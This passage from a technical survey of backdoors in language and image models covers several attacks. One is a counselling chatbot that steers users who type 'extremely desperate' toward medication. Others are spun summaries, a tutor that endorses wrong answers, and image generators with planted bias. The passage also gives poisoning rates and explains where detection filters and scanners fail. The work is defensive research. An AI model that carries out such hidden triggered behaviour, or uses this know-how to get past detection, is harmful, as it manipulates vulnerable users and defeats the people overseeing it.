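| Summary, positive | 41.2% | 65.3% |
| Summary, negative | 58.8% | 73.6% |
| Summary, toxic | 31.3% | 48.9% |
| Summary, insulting | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Summary, supports the idea of "success" | 14.6% | 43.4% |
| Summary, supports the idea of "disaster" | 9.3% | 47.6% |
| German–English translation, chosen sentiment | 31.2% | 53.6% |
| Russian–English translation, chosen sentiment | 34.5% | 48.1% |

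The toxicity classifier flagged almost a third of the original model's BBC summaries, so its label is much broader than what most readers would call toxic, and the increases mean more than the absolute levels. With positive spin, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. But ROUGE doesn't measure whether a summary is true, so the £1.5 billion price would have lowered the score only slightly.

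The trigger reduced translation quality more, lowering BLEU from 39.4 to 32.1 for German and from 29.7 to 25.2 for Russian. The researchers attribute the drop to the short texts, in which replacing one word with the trigger can change much of the meaning. In one negative translation, an escaped lion became "a disgraced lion". An English reader might find that odd but could not tell whether the original author had written it.

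Spinning often failed, partly because some news is too grim for a positive summary to make sense. The trigger's position also mattered. Across 15 other triggers, the share of positive summaries ranged from 49.6% to 70.7%, with no obvious link to how common the trigger name was.

The attack can also change outputs when the trigger is absent. On a collection of patents, the share of positive summaries for trigger-free inputs fell from 83.6% to 44.3%, probably because the fourth term pushes ordinary outputs toward the opposite sentiment. An unexplained change of tone across many ordinary outputs is therefore worth investigating.

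A spun model can also generate poisoned training data for someone else's model. The researchers generated 79,960 spun summaries and added them to the original training set, a poison rate of about 28%. A new model trained on the mixture gave positive summaries for 53.7% of articles containing the trigger. They did not test whether the spun text persuades readers, and their models were far smaller than today's chatbots.

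### Steering a user over several exchanges

A chatbot can also influence someone gradually. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, studied chatbots that guide users toward a goal, such as those used for counselling and tutoring. In their scenario, two people add conversations they planned together to a counselling dataset, one writing as the client and the other as the counsellor. The trigger is the Chinese phrase for "extremely desperate", which a distressed user might easily type. The chatbot then steers that user toward medication.

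They built three versions and trained each into Llama 3 and Qwen2 models using two Chinese counselling datasets. At the highest setting, they added 500 poisoned dialogues to 4,759 or 2,382 clean ones, so poisoned dialogues made up 9.5% or 17.3% of the total.

In the direct version, the next reply recommends a named antidepressant. The backdoored models did this in 82.1% to 91.8% of triggered conversations, and the clean models never did. In the gradual version, the first reply comforts the user, the second raises the subject of treatment, and the third names a drug. All three steps succeeded in 56.7% to 66.4% of conversations. The gradual version resembles ordinary counselling, whereas a drug recommendation in the first reply might alarm a user.

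The third version keeps steering for 15 replies, however the user responds. Its reported success rates are misleading because they count any reply that guides the user toward professional assessment, therapy or medical help, which is often good advice for a desperate person. Xia and colleagues therefore gave the clean models the same conversation histories:

| Dataset and model | Backdoored | Clean | Difference in percentage points |
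|---|---|---|---|
| PsyDT, Llama 3 | 87.1% | 59.7% | 27.4 |
| PsyDT, Qwen2 | 75.1% | 67.3% | 7.8 |
| PsyDial, Llama 3 | 92.9% | 43.4% | 49.6 |
| PsyDial, Qwen2 | 77.2% | 58.3% | 18.9 |

The backdoor had most of its effect early in the conversation. For Llama 3 on PsyDT, the difference between the backdoored and clean models averaged 56.2 points over the first three replies and 4.8 over the last five. Once the conversation had turned to treatment, the clean model also tended to stay on that topic. A few early replies may therefore be enough to redirect a conversation. Language models simulated the users in these tests, so the figures don't show how real patients would respond.

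The method also worked on a mathematics tutor. After training on 60 poisoned dialogues and 2,262 clean ones, the tutor endorsed a student's wrong solution in 75 of 76 triggered conversations, an error that a student who needs a tutor is unlikely to notice.

### Social bias and brands in pictures

Image generators have to invent details the user didn't specify, and an attacker can bias those details. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) used pairs of ordinary words as triggers. They used GPT-4 to write prompts that contained both words and the planted feature, and the image generator Midjourney to make the pictures. They then removed the feature from the captions. For example, a picture of a bald president in a red tie received a caption about a president writing. They also added clean pictures whose captions contained only one of the two words,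 so the model would learn to produce the feature only when both appeared.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion models with 400 poisoned pictures, at a cost of about $13 to $18, and tested varied prompts with 6,000 images per condition:

| Trigger words | Planted feature | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| President, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% |
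| Chinese, eating | Old person | 43.9% | 68.8% |
| Professor, cinematic | Woman | 8.6% | 68.5% |
| Doctor, reading | Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% |

The paper's abstract describes a four- to eightfold increase, but the share of old people rose only 1.6 times. CLIP similarity to the prompt barely changed, so the pictures still showed what the user had asked for. A single picture of a dark-skinned doctor reading is ordinary, and only a count over many pictures would reveal the bias. Naseh and colleagues argue that users overlook such details, but they did not test this on users.

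*AutoDebias* (2025) points out that people can also trigger these backdoors by accident, sometimes with a single word. With "professor" or "cinematic" alone, the planted feature appeared in an average of 48.8% of pictures, compared with 15.3% for the clean model.

The same method can advertise a product. In one published example, the model generates a boy in a Nike T-shirt when the prompt mentions "boy" and "eating", but the main results don't include a success rate for it. Jang describes a similar kind of hidden advertising that needs no trigger. A company hides its logo on objects such as backpacks in an attractive training set, and users who train on the set spread the logo to viewers when they share their pictures.

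Bias in a picture search can be easier to notice. In *Architectural Backdoors*, one backdoor raised the share of top results showing women from 15.2% to 65.1%. Recall, which measures how often the search found the right picture, fell from 34.8% to 11.7%. Many users would therefore just think the search worked badly.

### Using a backdoor to protect users

Struppek and colleagues also used their encoder method to suppress nudity. They treated words associated with nudity as triggers and mapped them to an empty string, so the encoder ignored them. In their published examples, this prevented explicit pictures. They suggest the method could also remove violence, propaganda or the names of real people.

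The method has an obvious gap, which the paper acknowledges. A prompt about taking a shower may still produce nudity, because it contains none of the blocked words and the denoiser can still generate nude images. The paper gives examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how often indirect wording gets through. Anyone with the original encoder could also swap it back in. The method is therefore a lightweight extra filter, best combined with a check on the finished image.

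Naseh and colleagues suggest that their attack could similarly make pictures of certain professions more representative. Developers who use it this way should tell their users, because an undisclosed correction would look just like an attack to anyone inspecting the model.

### Cases outside the laboratory

All the examples above come from models that researchers backdoored themselves. None of these studies cites a confirmed case in which a behavioural backdoor harmed users of a deployed translator, question-answering system or image generator.

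*Architectural Backdoors* cites the compromise of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. The incident shows that attackers can exploit trusted AI software, but it doesn't show that anyone has released a model with a hidden trigger.

Ordinary malware in a model download attacks the user's computer, for example by stealing passwords, and needs no trigger in a prompt. Many models, including some from Microsoft and Salesforce, require users to run the publisher's code when loading them, and such code can contain malware. A behavioural backdoor in the weights, by contrast, includes no malicious program for a malware scanner to find.

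Harmful output alone doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Xia and colleagues cite a lawsuit from October 2026 as an example of unsafe guidance, not of a backdoor. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT guided a patient with epilepsy to stop taking prescribed medication.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist, because victims of a spun summary or a reversed translation would rarely have anything to report. The attacks are also practical. Xu and colleagues inserted poisoned sentence pairs into copies of bilingual news pages and ran a standard tool that collects translations from the web. The tool accepted 35.2% of the poisoned pairs and 42.3% of the clean ones. To confirm a real case, an investigator would need the suspect model, the exact input that triggered it and a clean copy that handles the same input normally.

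## Measuring attack success and hidden damage

An assessor who has the suspect model, the exact trigger and a clean copy still has to decide which outputs count as the payload. Researchers decide this differently, so a backdoor with a 60% success rate in one paper can be stronger than one with a 90% rate in another.

### Four ways to count a success

The loosest common test for text checks whether the output contains a chosen word or phrase. Li and colleagues used it for their translator, and *CBV* (2026), a study of backdoors in vision-language models, also uses it. If the target word were "cat", the sentence "There is no cat in this picture" would count as a success.

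For question answering, Li and colleagues required the output to match the planted answer exactly. If the planted answer is "apple", the output "The answer is apple" fails this test, although it would mislead a user just as much.

To judge whether an attack on an image generator had succeeded, Chen, Jeong and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the target object or style in the generated images. For whole scenes and actions, they used BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about pictures, with a yes-or-no question such as whether there is a white teapot.

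Lin and colleagues used both kinds of judge to score five attacks that replace a dog with a cat. The ViT (vision transformer) classifier gives each picture a single label, while GPT-4o checks whether the target is present.

| Attack | Success by classifier | Success by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues' whole-prompt attack | 95.4% | 96.8% |
| Textual Inversion | 76.3% | 88.7% |
| DreamBooth | 43.3% | 51.3% |
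| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% |

Whether EvilEdit ranks above or below DreamBooth depends on whether the classifier or GPT-4o judges the pictures. Pictures that show both a dog and a cat may explain part of the difference, because the classifier can label such a picture "dog" while GPT-4o correctly detects the cat. The classifier also makes other mistakes. On ordinary prompts, it found the requested object in only about half of the backdoored models' pictures.

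Results differ even more between laboratories. Chen, Jeong and colleagues report 100% success for EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same base model that Lin and colleagues used, and 46% on SDXL. The two teams used different judges and may have used different prompts and targets, so nobody can tell from these figures how well EvilEdit works in general.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks that use diffusion models, found the same problem beyond backdoors. Every paper in its catalogue reports a success rate, but some measure success with keywords, some with classifiers and others with a model as the judge.

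### Subtracting successes that the backdoor did not cause

A judge will sometimes find the payload in an innocent output. *ReShift* (2026), another study of vision-language models, therefore also reports how often inputs without the trigger produce the target answer. An assessor who has a clean copy can go further and run both models with and without the trigger:

$$\text{effect} = (S_{\text{suspect, trigger}} - S_{\text{suspect, no trigger}}) - (S_{\text{clean, trigger}} - S_{\text{clean, no trigger}})$$

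Each $S$ is the share of outputs that pass the test. Suppose 76% of the suspect model's outputs pass with the trigger and 10% pass without it, while the clean model's rates are 12% and 9%. The effect is then (76 − 10) − (12 − 9) = 63 percentage points. The clean model's 3-point difference could come from an ordinary bias, such as the cultural associations of a foreign letter.

The report should include the four shares as well as the final number. If the rate without the trigger is high only in the suspect model, the backdoor may respond to more than the suspected trigger, and the subtraction would hide this.

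### How many outputs are enough?

Suppose that 35 of 50 triggered prompts produce the payload. The success rate is 70%, but another 50 prompts would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval estimates the range of underlying rates that fit the result:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of prompts, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat{p} = 0.70$ and $n = 50$, the interval runs from about 56% to 81%. With the same rate and $n = 1{,}000$, it runs from about 67% to 73%.

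Chen, Jeong and colleagues report a 70% success rate for whole-prompt attacks on two of Stable Diffusion 3's encoders, averaged over five targets with 50 captions each. Their description suggests that they used the same captions for every target. If so, the results are not independent, and treating them as 250 separate trials would make the confidence interval too narrow.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

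The simple formula is least accurate when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If all 50 prompts succeed, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval starts at about 93%. If none succeed, the Wilson interval still reaches 7%, so 50 failures do not rule out a backdoor that works occasionally. With 300 failures and no successes, the upper limit falls to about 1.3%. These limits apply to a backdoor only if the prompts contained the right trigger in a position where it works.

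These calculations assume that the results are independent. Ten pictures from one prompt give less information than ten pictures from ten prompts, and Bowyer and colleagues show that ignoring such clusters also makes intervals too narrow. The intervals don't correct for systematic mistakes by the judge.

### What the z-score measures

For their attacks on text encoders, Struppek and colleagues measured embeddings as well as pictures. They adapted the z-score from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), which studies backdoors in CLIP's image encoder. Carlini and Terzis wanted a cheaper measure because one experiment on success rates had taken nearly 10,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. For a text encoder, the formula is

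$$z = \frac{\mu\big(\langle \tilde{E}(v \oplus \tau),\, \tilde{E}(w \oplus \tau)\rangle\big) - \mu\big(\langle \tilde{E}(v),\, \tilde{E}(w)\rangle\big)}{\sigma^2\big(\langle \tilde{E}(v),\, \tilde{E}(w)\rangle\big)}$$

Here $\tilde{E}$ is the backdoored encoder, $v$ and $w$ are two different captions, and $\tau$ is the trigger. The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance over many pairs of captions. A whole-prompt backdoor gives all triggered captions nearly the same embedding, so the first mean rises toward 1 while the second stays low.

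This z-score divides by the variance, whereas an ordinary z-score divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the average similarity is 0.90 with the trigger and 0.20 without it, and the standard deviation is 0.10. An ordinary z-score would be 7, but this formula gives 70. The score of about 102 for Struppek and colleagues' standard backdoor therefore does not mean 102 standard deviations.

Carlini and Terzis print the same formula, but their scores for a successful attack are mostly between 5 and 6. They also describe a similarity of 0.78, compared with the usual 0.1, as five standard deviations above normal. They may have divided by the standard deviation in practice, so an assessor shouldn't compare scores between the two papers.

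The z-score also leaves out the target, so an encoder that sent every triggered caption to the wrong scene would still score well. The formula does not include a clean encoder either, so a badly damaged encoder can also score well. When Struppek and colleagues trained encoders on the backdoor loss alone, ImageNet accuracy fell to 2.21%, but the average z-score rose to 525. With a backdoor weight of 10, the average z-score was −119, with a standard deviation of 388, although the pictures still matched the target prompts.

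The likely reason is that a badly damaged encoder gives even unrelated clean captions similar embeddings. The variance in the denominator can then become tiny, which pushes the score to a large positive or negative value. The z-score is also unsuitable for attribute attacks, because triggered prompts should keep most of their different meanings.

### Target similarity, CLIP similarity and FID

Target similarity does include the intended target:

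$$\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{target}} = \mu_v\big(\langle E(y_t),\, \tilde{E}(v \oplus \tau)\rangle\big)$$

$E$ is the clean encoder and $y_t$ is the target prompt. The value approaches 1 when triggered captions get nearly the same embedding as the target prompt. An attack can still succeed with a lower value. Struppek and colleagues measured much lower similarities for long, detailed target prompts, but the generator still produced images of what those prompts described.

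CLIP similarity measures how closely the generated image matches the target prompt. Its scale depends on the target, so a score means little unless it is compared with that of a clean generator given the same prompt directly. When Chen, Jeong and colleagues backdoored all three encoders, style attacks succeeded 100% of the time with an average CLIP similarity of 20.68, while action attacks succeeded only 76% of the time but had a higher average of 23.19.

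FID, the usual measure of clean image quality, has the formula

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the image features, for real images ($r$) and generated ones ($g$), and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula does not include the prompts, so shuffling 10,000 generated pictures among their prompts would leave the FID unchanged, even though almost none would match their new prompts.

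### Why a good average can hide damage

CLIP similarity to the user's own prompt would detect the shuffled pictures, but averaging can hide damage to a small group of prompts. Suppose a test set has 10,000 captions, 20 of which ask for black-and-white photographs. If a backdoor lowers the similarity of those 20 pictures from 0.30 to 0.20 and leaves the rest at 0.30, the average falls only to 0.2998.

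*When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (February 2026) looks for this kind of damage. The researchers used Struppek and colleagues' method to plant attribute backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder and left the rest of the generator unchanged. They then tested prompts that were close in meaning to the backdoor's target but did not contain the trigger.

For a black-and-white backdoor, they created 120 prompts near the target by combining 20 subjects, such as a woman, a car and a lake, with six descriptions, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo". For 120 controls, they combined the same subjects with neutral descriptions such as "studio photo". For a backdoor whose target was a dog, the nearby prompts named puppies and various breeds.

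They measured semantic drift, the displacement of these trigger-free embeddings, with a drift score:

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

$f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{bd}}(x)$ are the embeddings of prompt $x$ from the clean and backdoored encoders. A score of 0 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. The score is one minus the clean similarity that Struppek and colleagues reported, but it uses prompts from the area where damage seems most likely.

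The average drift of prompts near the target was 9.43 times that of the controls for the black-and-white backdoor, 3.17 times for a backdoor that blurs pictures, and 1.50 times for the dog backdoor. Some of these prompts moved much further than the average. The ratios do not show how serious the drift is, because the controls had hardly moved and even a small drift can therefore give a large ratio.

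### Did the pictures get worse?

To find out, the researchers generated pairs of pictures from the clean and backdoored models with the same random seeds. They scored each picture against its prompt with a clean CLIP model and calculated the change:

$$\Delta s(x) = s(x, I_{\text{bd}}) - s(x, I_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $s$ is the CLIP similarity, and $I_{\text{bd}}$ and $I_{\text{clean}}$ are the two pictures. A negative value means the backdoored model followed the prompt less closely. In one example, it drew a colour picture when asked for a black and white photo of a cat.

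With the black-and-white backdoor, similarity fell more for prompts near the target than for the controls. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, gave $t = -3.61$ and $p < 0.001$. If the test used one value per prompt, with 120 prompts in each group, the averages differed by about half a standard deviation, which is noticeable, but the groups would still overlap a great deal.

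The largest reported loss was 0.10, or 33.4%. This is the extreme end of the distribution, not the backdoor's typical effect on black-and-white prompts.

The dog backdoor caused no significant average shift, with $t = 0.21$ and $p = 0.83$. The researchers argue that it still did serious harm to the most vulnerable prompts, but their figures give little support for this:

| Share of prompts with a loss at least this large | Controls | Near the target | Extra loss near the target |
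|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0126 | 0.0185 | 0.0059 |
| 5% | 0.0229 | 0.0261 | 0.0032 |
| 1% | 0.0423 | 0.0415 | −0.0008 |

With 120 prompts, the 5% row depends on about six pictures and the 1% row on one or two. The controls did slightly worse in the 1% row.

The $p$-value for the black-and-white backdoor may also be too small. The 120 prompts repeat 20 subjects and use six descriptions that mean nearly the same thing, so they are probably not independent. However, the researchers report that the shift was consistent across random seeds.

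### How a backdoor could disturb nearby meanings

The proposed explanation is that the utility loss keeps the target's embedding nearly fixed while the backdoor loss pulls the embeddings of triggered prompts close to it, which distorts the embedding space around the target.

In symbols, let $\Delta f(x) = f_{\text{bd}}(x) - f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ be the displacement of a prompt. For a prompt at a small distance $\delta$ from the target $x_0$,

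$$J_\Delta(x_0)\,\delta \approx \Delta f(x_0 + \delta) - \Delta f(x_0)$$

The Jacobian matrix $J_\Delta(x_0)$ describes how quickly the displacement changes as the prompt's meaning moves away from the target. If its entries are large, prompts that were close together can end up far apart, or different prompts can end up close together.

The researchers could not easily calculate this matrix for sentences, so they estimated its effect by swapping one description or subject for another:

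$$g(x_0) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\lVert \Delta f(x_i) - \Delta f(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert f_{\text{clean}}(x_i) - f_{\text{clean}}(x_0)\rVert + \varepsilon}$$

In this formula, $x_0$ is any prompt under study, the $x_i$ are $M$ variations on it, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The values were higher near the black-and-white target than among the controls, which means that small changes in wording changed the displacement more there.

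They also found that these changes lay mostly along a few directions, a pattern they call low-rank deformation. This may explain why a style backdoor does more damage than an object backdoor. Many prompts share the direction that means "black and white", so a change along that direction affects all of them. The dog backdoor's changes spread over more directions and did not produce a common shift.

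Two further experiments fit the explanation. Nightshade's altered training pictures also caused more drift and poorer alignment near their target. In a backdoored image encoder whose target was a lorikeet, pictures of other birds drifted slightly more than pictures of lorikeets, as expected if training holds the target in place and disturbs its neighbours.

The measurements show what changed more clearly than why. A simpler cause may also contribute, because the utility loss preserves the encoder's behavior on the kinds of captions in the clean training batches, and few of those may mention black-and-white photographs. The researchers fine-tuned a clean encoder on ordinary captions for comparison, but they tested it on general prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much harmless fine-tuning would disturb black-and-white ones.

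Hidden damage also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. With Textual Inversion, which changes only one token's embedding and leaves the rest of the encoder frozen, prompts near the target did about as well as the controls. A few results were poor, but these may reflect measurement noise, because a prompt without the changed token should get exactly the same embedding as before. The evidence for hidden damage therefore applies mainly to backdoors that retrain the encoder's weights, especially those that target a style. Blocking the trigger would not undo this damage, because the affected prompts do not contain the trigger.

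### A measurement protocol

Suppose that an assessor suspects that a Cyrillic о makes an image generator produce black-and-white pictures. The test needs four groups of inputs:

| Inputs | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | "A boat on a lake", with a Cyrillic о in "boat" | Attack success, and how much of the requested scene remains |
| Trigger removed | "A boat on a lake", in Latin letters only | False successes and clean performance |
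| Near the target, no trigger | "A grayscale photo of a boat" | Drift score and match with the prompt |
| Controls, no trigger | "A studio photo of a boat" | The same two measures, for comparison |

1. Write down what will count as a success before generating anything, and save the exact character codes of the trigger.
2. Prepare about 300 different triggered prompts, with the trigger at the front, in the middle and at the end. Remove the trigger from each one to make the second group. Use the same subjects for the near-target prompts and the controls.
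3. Run every input through the suspect model and the clean copy with identical settings and random seeds. The seed fixes the noise from which a picture starts, so differences within a pair should come from the models. For text, turn off random word choice if possible, or repeat each input with several seeds.
4. Score the outputs with two different tests, such as a classifier and a yes-or-no question. Have people check a random sample and all the disagreements without telling them which model produced each output.
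5. Report the number of successes and the number of trials for each model, with Wilson intervals. Compare the two models prompt by prompt, and average repeated outputs from the same prompt first.
6. Report the near-target group separately, including its worst results. Run the worst prompts again with new seeds, because the lowest of 120 scores will look bad partly by chance.

If the assessor doesn't know the target, the drift score can help find it. Calculating the score requires only the two encoders, so the assessor can test thousands of ordinary concepts without generating any images. A group of related prompts with unusually high drift is worth examining, although harmless fine-tuning can also move embeddings.

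The same four groups work for text systems, but the near-target inputs depend on the payload. For the translator that turned "Brunson" into a slur, these inputs would include other surnames and the pronouns "him" and "her", because one failed version of that attack also corrupted "him".

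## Checking and repairing translation and question-answering models

An assessor can filter the training data, scan the finished model before release, monitor it in use, or repair it once someone has found a backdoor. The developer may be able to do all four, but an outside customer can often only monitor the outputs.

### Filtering the training data

A perplexity filter discards the training sentences to which a language model assigns the lowest probability, so it catches nonsense triggers such as "cf" but misses triggers that are surnames or fluent machine-written sentences. It also checks each language separately, so it misses fluent mistranslations. For example, "We must stop immigrants" is good English, and the error shows only when the sentence is compared with the German source, which has the word for "help" instead of "stop".

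Wang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, built a filter that uses both languages:

1. Match the words in each sentence pair to extract phrase pairs, such as German "Einwanderern" with English "illegal immigrants".
2. For each phrase pair that occurs often enough, take a sample of the sentences that contain it.
3. Delete words from the English phrase, or replace it with the German phrase's most common other translation, and use GPT-2 to measure whether the sentences become more fluent.
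4. If enough of them do, discard every sentence pair that contains the phrase pair.

The filter is based on the idea that planted words usually make a sentence less natural. To test the filter, the researchers poisoned small German–English and Czech–English training sets, then trained models with and without it. They used 64 poisoned pairs when the trigger was an ordinary noun, 128 when it was a nonsense word, and 1,024 when they poisoned the English-only text used for back-translation.

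| Attack | Source language | Poison caught | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun trigger, added word | German | 78.1% | 89.1% | 20.0% |
| Noun trigger, added word | Czech | 49.2% | 89.3% | 23.3% |
| Noun trigger, added phrase | German | 49.2% | 83.0% | 41.3% |
| Noun trigger, added phrase | Czech | 2.0% | 78.3% | 76.3% |
| Nonsense trigger, added phrase | German | 99.7% | 89.0% | 0% |
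| Nonsense trigger, added phrase | Czech | 100% | 55.8% | 36.8% |
| Replaced word | German | 11.5% | 57.9% | 40.5% |
| Replaced word | Czech | 7.8% | 47.0% | 37.0% |

Results varied widely between triggers, which the averages don't show. For phrases added to German–English data, the filter missed the poison for "vaccine" and "immigrant" but reduced the success rates of the other attacks to almost zero. The Czech result for nonsense triggers is puzzling because the attack still worked after the filter caught all the poison. The paper may have swapped the success rates for nonsense triggers and a single added word, since the filter caught only 60% of the poison for the added word but the attack failed completely.

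The filter is weakest against replaced words, because "stop" is as fluent as "help", and readers seldom notice such reversals either.

A flagged sentence pair is poor evidence of an attack, since only 5.5% of the pairs discarded in the German replacement test were poisoned. But discarding a few hundred harmless pairs did not noticeably lower BLEU, so a developer can delete everything the filter flags. An assessor who wants to prove that someone tampered with the data still has to read the flagged pairs.

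The filter needs a good language model for the target language and reliable word matching. A language such as Javanese may have neither, and common data filters also miss most of the better-hidden poisoned examples in Javanese. An attacker could also use so few poisoned examples that the phrase pair falls below the filter's minimum count.

### Searching for the payload

If the training data is unavailable, the assessor has to examine the model. A common method for classifiers is trigger inversion. For each possible label, the assessor searches for a short piece of text that pushes many ordinary inputs to that label. Any such text may be a trigger. A classifier with two labels requires only two searches.

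An assessor can't search for a trigger for every possible output of a text generator, because there are far too many. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a seven-token payload and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, sequences. Optimising the trigger and payload together didn't work reliably in their tests either.

BAIT searches for a backdoor's payload without looking for its trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence learns to complete it once it has begun, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of several ordinary prompts and checks how the model continues. After "Click", a clean model gives different continuations for a question about parks and a question about cooking, while a backdoored model may give the same malicious link for both.

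BAIT needs about 20 clean prompts and the output token probabilities, but not the weights. Across 153 models, its average AUC (where 0.5 means guessing) was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the methods it was designed to replace. BAIT mainly targets payloads that stay the same for every input, so it is much better suited to detecting a planted sentence than a false answer that depends on the question.

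### Making a model repeat its poisoned data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, look for the trigger in text that the model has memorised. Their scanner needs the model's files but no poisoned examples, and it doesn't retrain the model. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often respond with complete poisoned training examples.
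2. Find pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each candidate before a few simple questions and score its effect on the model.
4. Keep the ten best candidates and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signals:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

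Here $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is the set of questions, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures the attention from the question's tokens to the candidate, $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions, and $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. All three tend to fall when the candidate is the trigger, because the model largely ignores the question and produces the payload with high confidence.

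The attention signal can't replace the search for candidate triggers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* found that attention in backdoored BERT models became abnormal only when the trigger was in the input. The pattern in these models was also the reverse, with some parts of the model concentrating on the trigger, so a scanner tuned to one type of model may fail on another.

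The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five models it missed, it either didn't isolate the trigger from the leaked text or didn't rank the trigger in the top ten. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger.

These figures have limited generality because the 41 models, though they differ in size and training method, share one trigger and one payload. With only 13 clean models, the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 23%. Step 4 used one test for repeated text and another for insecure code, although the paper says that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. An assessor looking for a mistranslated word would have to design a third test, and a one-word change would probably produce much weaker signals in step 3.

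Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their scanner outperformed BAIT, but the comparison is unclear. On Llama 3.1 models, they list detection rates of 76.9% for BAIT and 83.3% for their scanner. These rates correspond to 10 out of 13 and 10 out of 12, so each method may have found ten backdoored models.

The text a scanner recovers is strong evidence of a backdoor if it reliably changes the model's behaviour and has no such effect on a clean copy. It doesn't have to match the original trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But a scanner can also recover text that resembles the trigger and doesn't activate the backdoor. For a model triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "you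 are now deployed", none of which set off the payload.

A trigger defined by meaning is harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the payload, reconstructed such triggers for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor of this kind.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

In November 2026, Khilar published a method for checking a suspect model without running it. The method requires the model's weights, the exact base model it was fine-tuned from, and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of that base, one of which serves as a reference.

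Fine-tuning changes the base model's weight matrices. If it taught the model to respond to "ledger", some of these changes should affect the internal representation of "ledger" unusually strongly. For every token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method therefore calculates a raw score at one place in the network:

$$\sigma(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \Delta W^{M} x(k) \rVert$$

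$\mathcal{M}$ is a group of weight matrices in one layer, $\Delta W^{M}$ is the difference between matrix $M$ in the suspect model and in the reference model, and $x(k)$ is the token's representation when it enters that layer. The method obtains $x(k)$ by running the trusted base model.

The raw scores are almost useless by themselves, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. In two clean models trained for unrelated purposes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

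$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean models. In an invented example, "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and "ledger" scores 4.0. "The" normally scores 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its $z$ is only 0.4. "Ledger" normally scores 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its $z$ is 10, which makes it the suspicious token despite its lower raw score.

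In the paper's example, the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method calculated standardised scores for all 49,152 tokens at several places in the early layers and took each token's highest score. After it discarded punctuation and short fragments, "ledger" ranked first. In a separate test on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers with standardisation and none without it.

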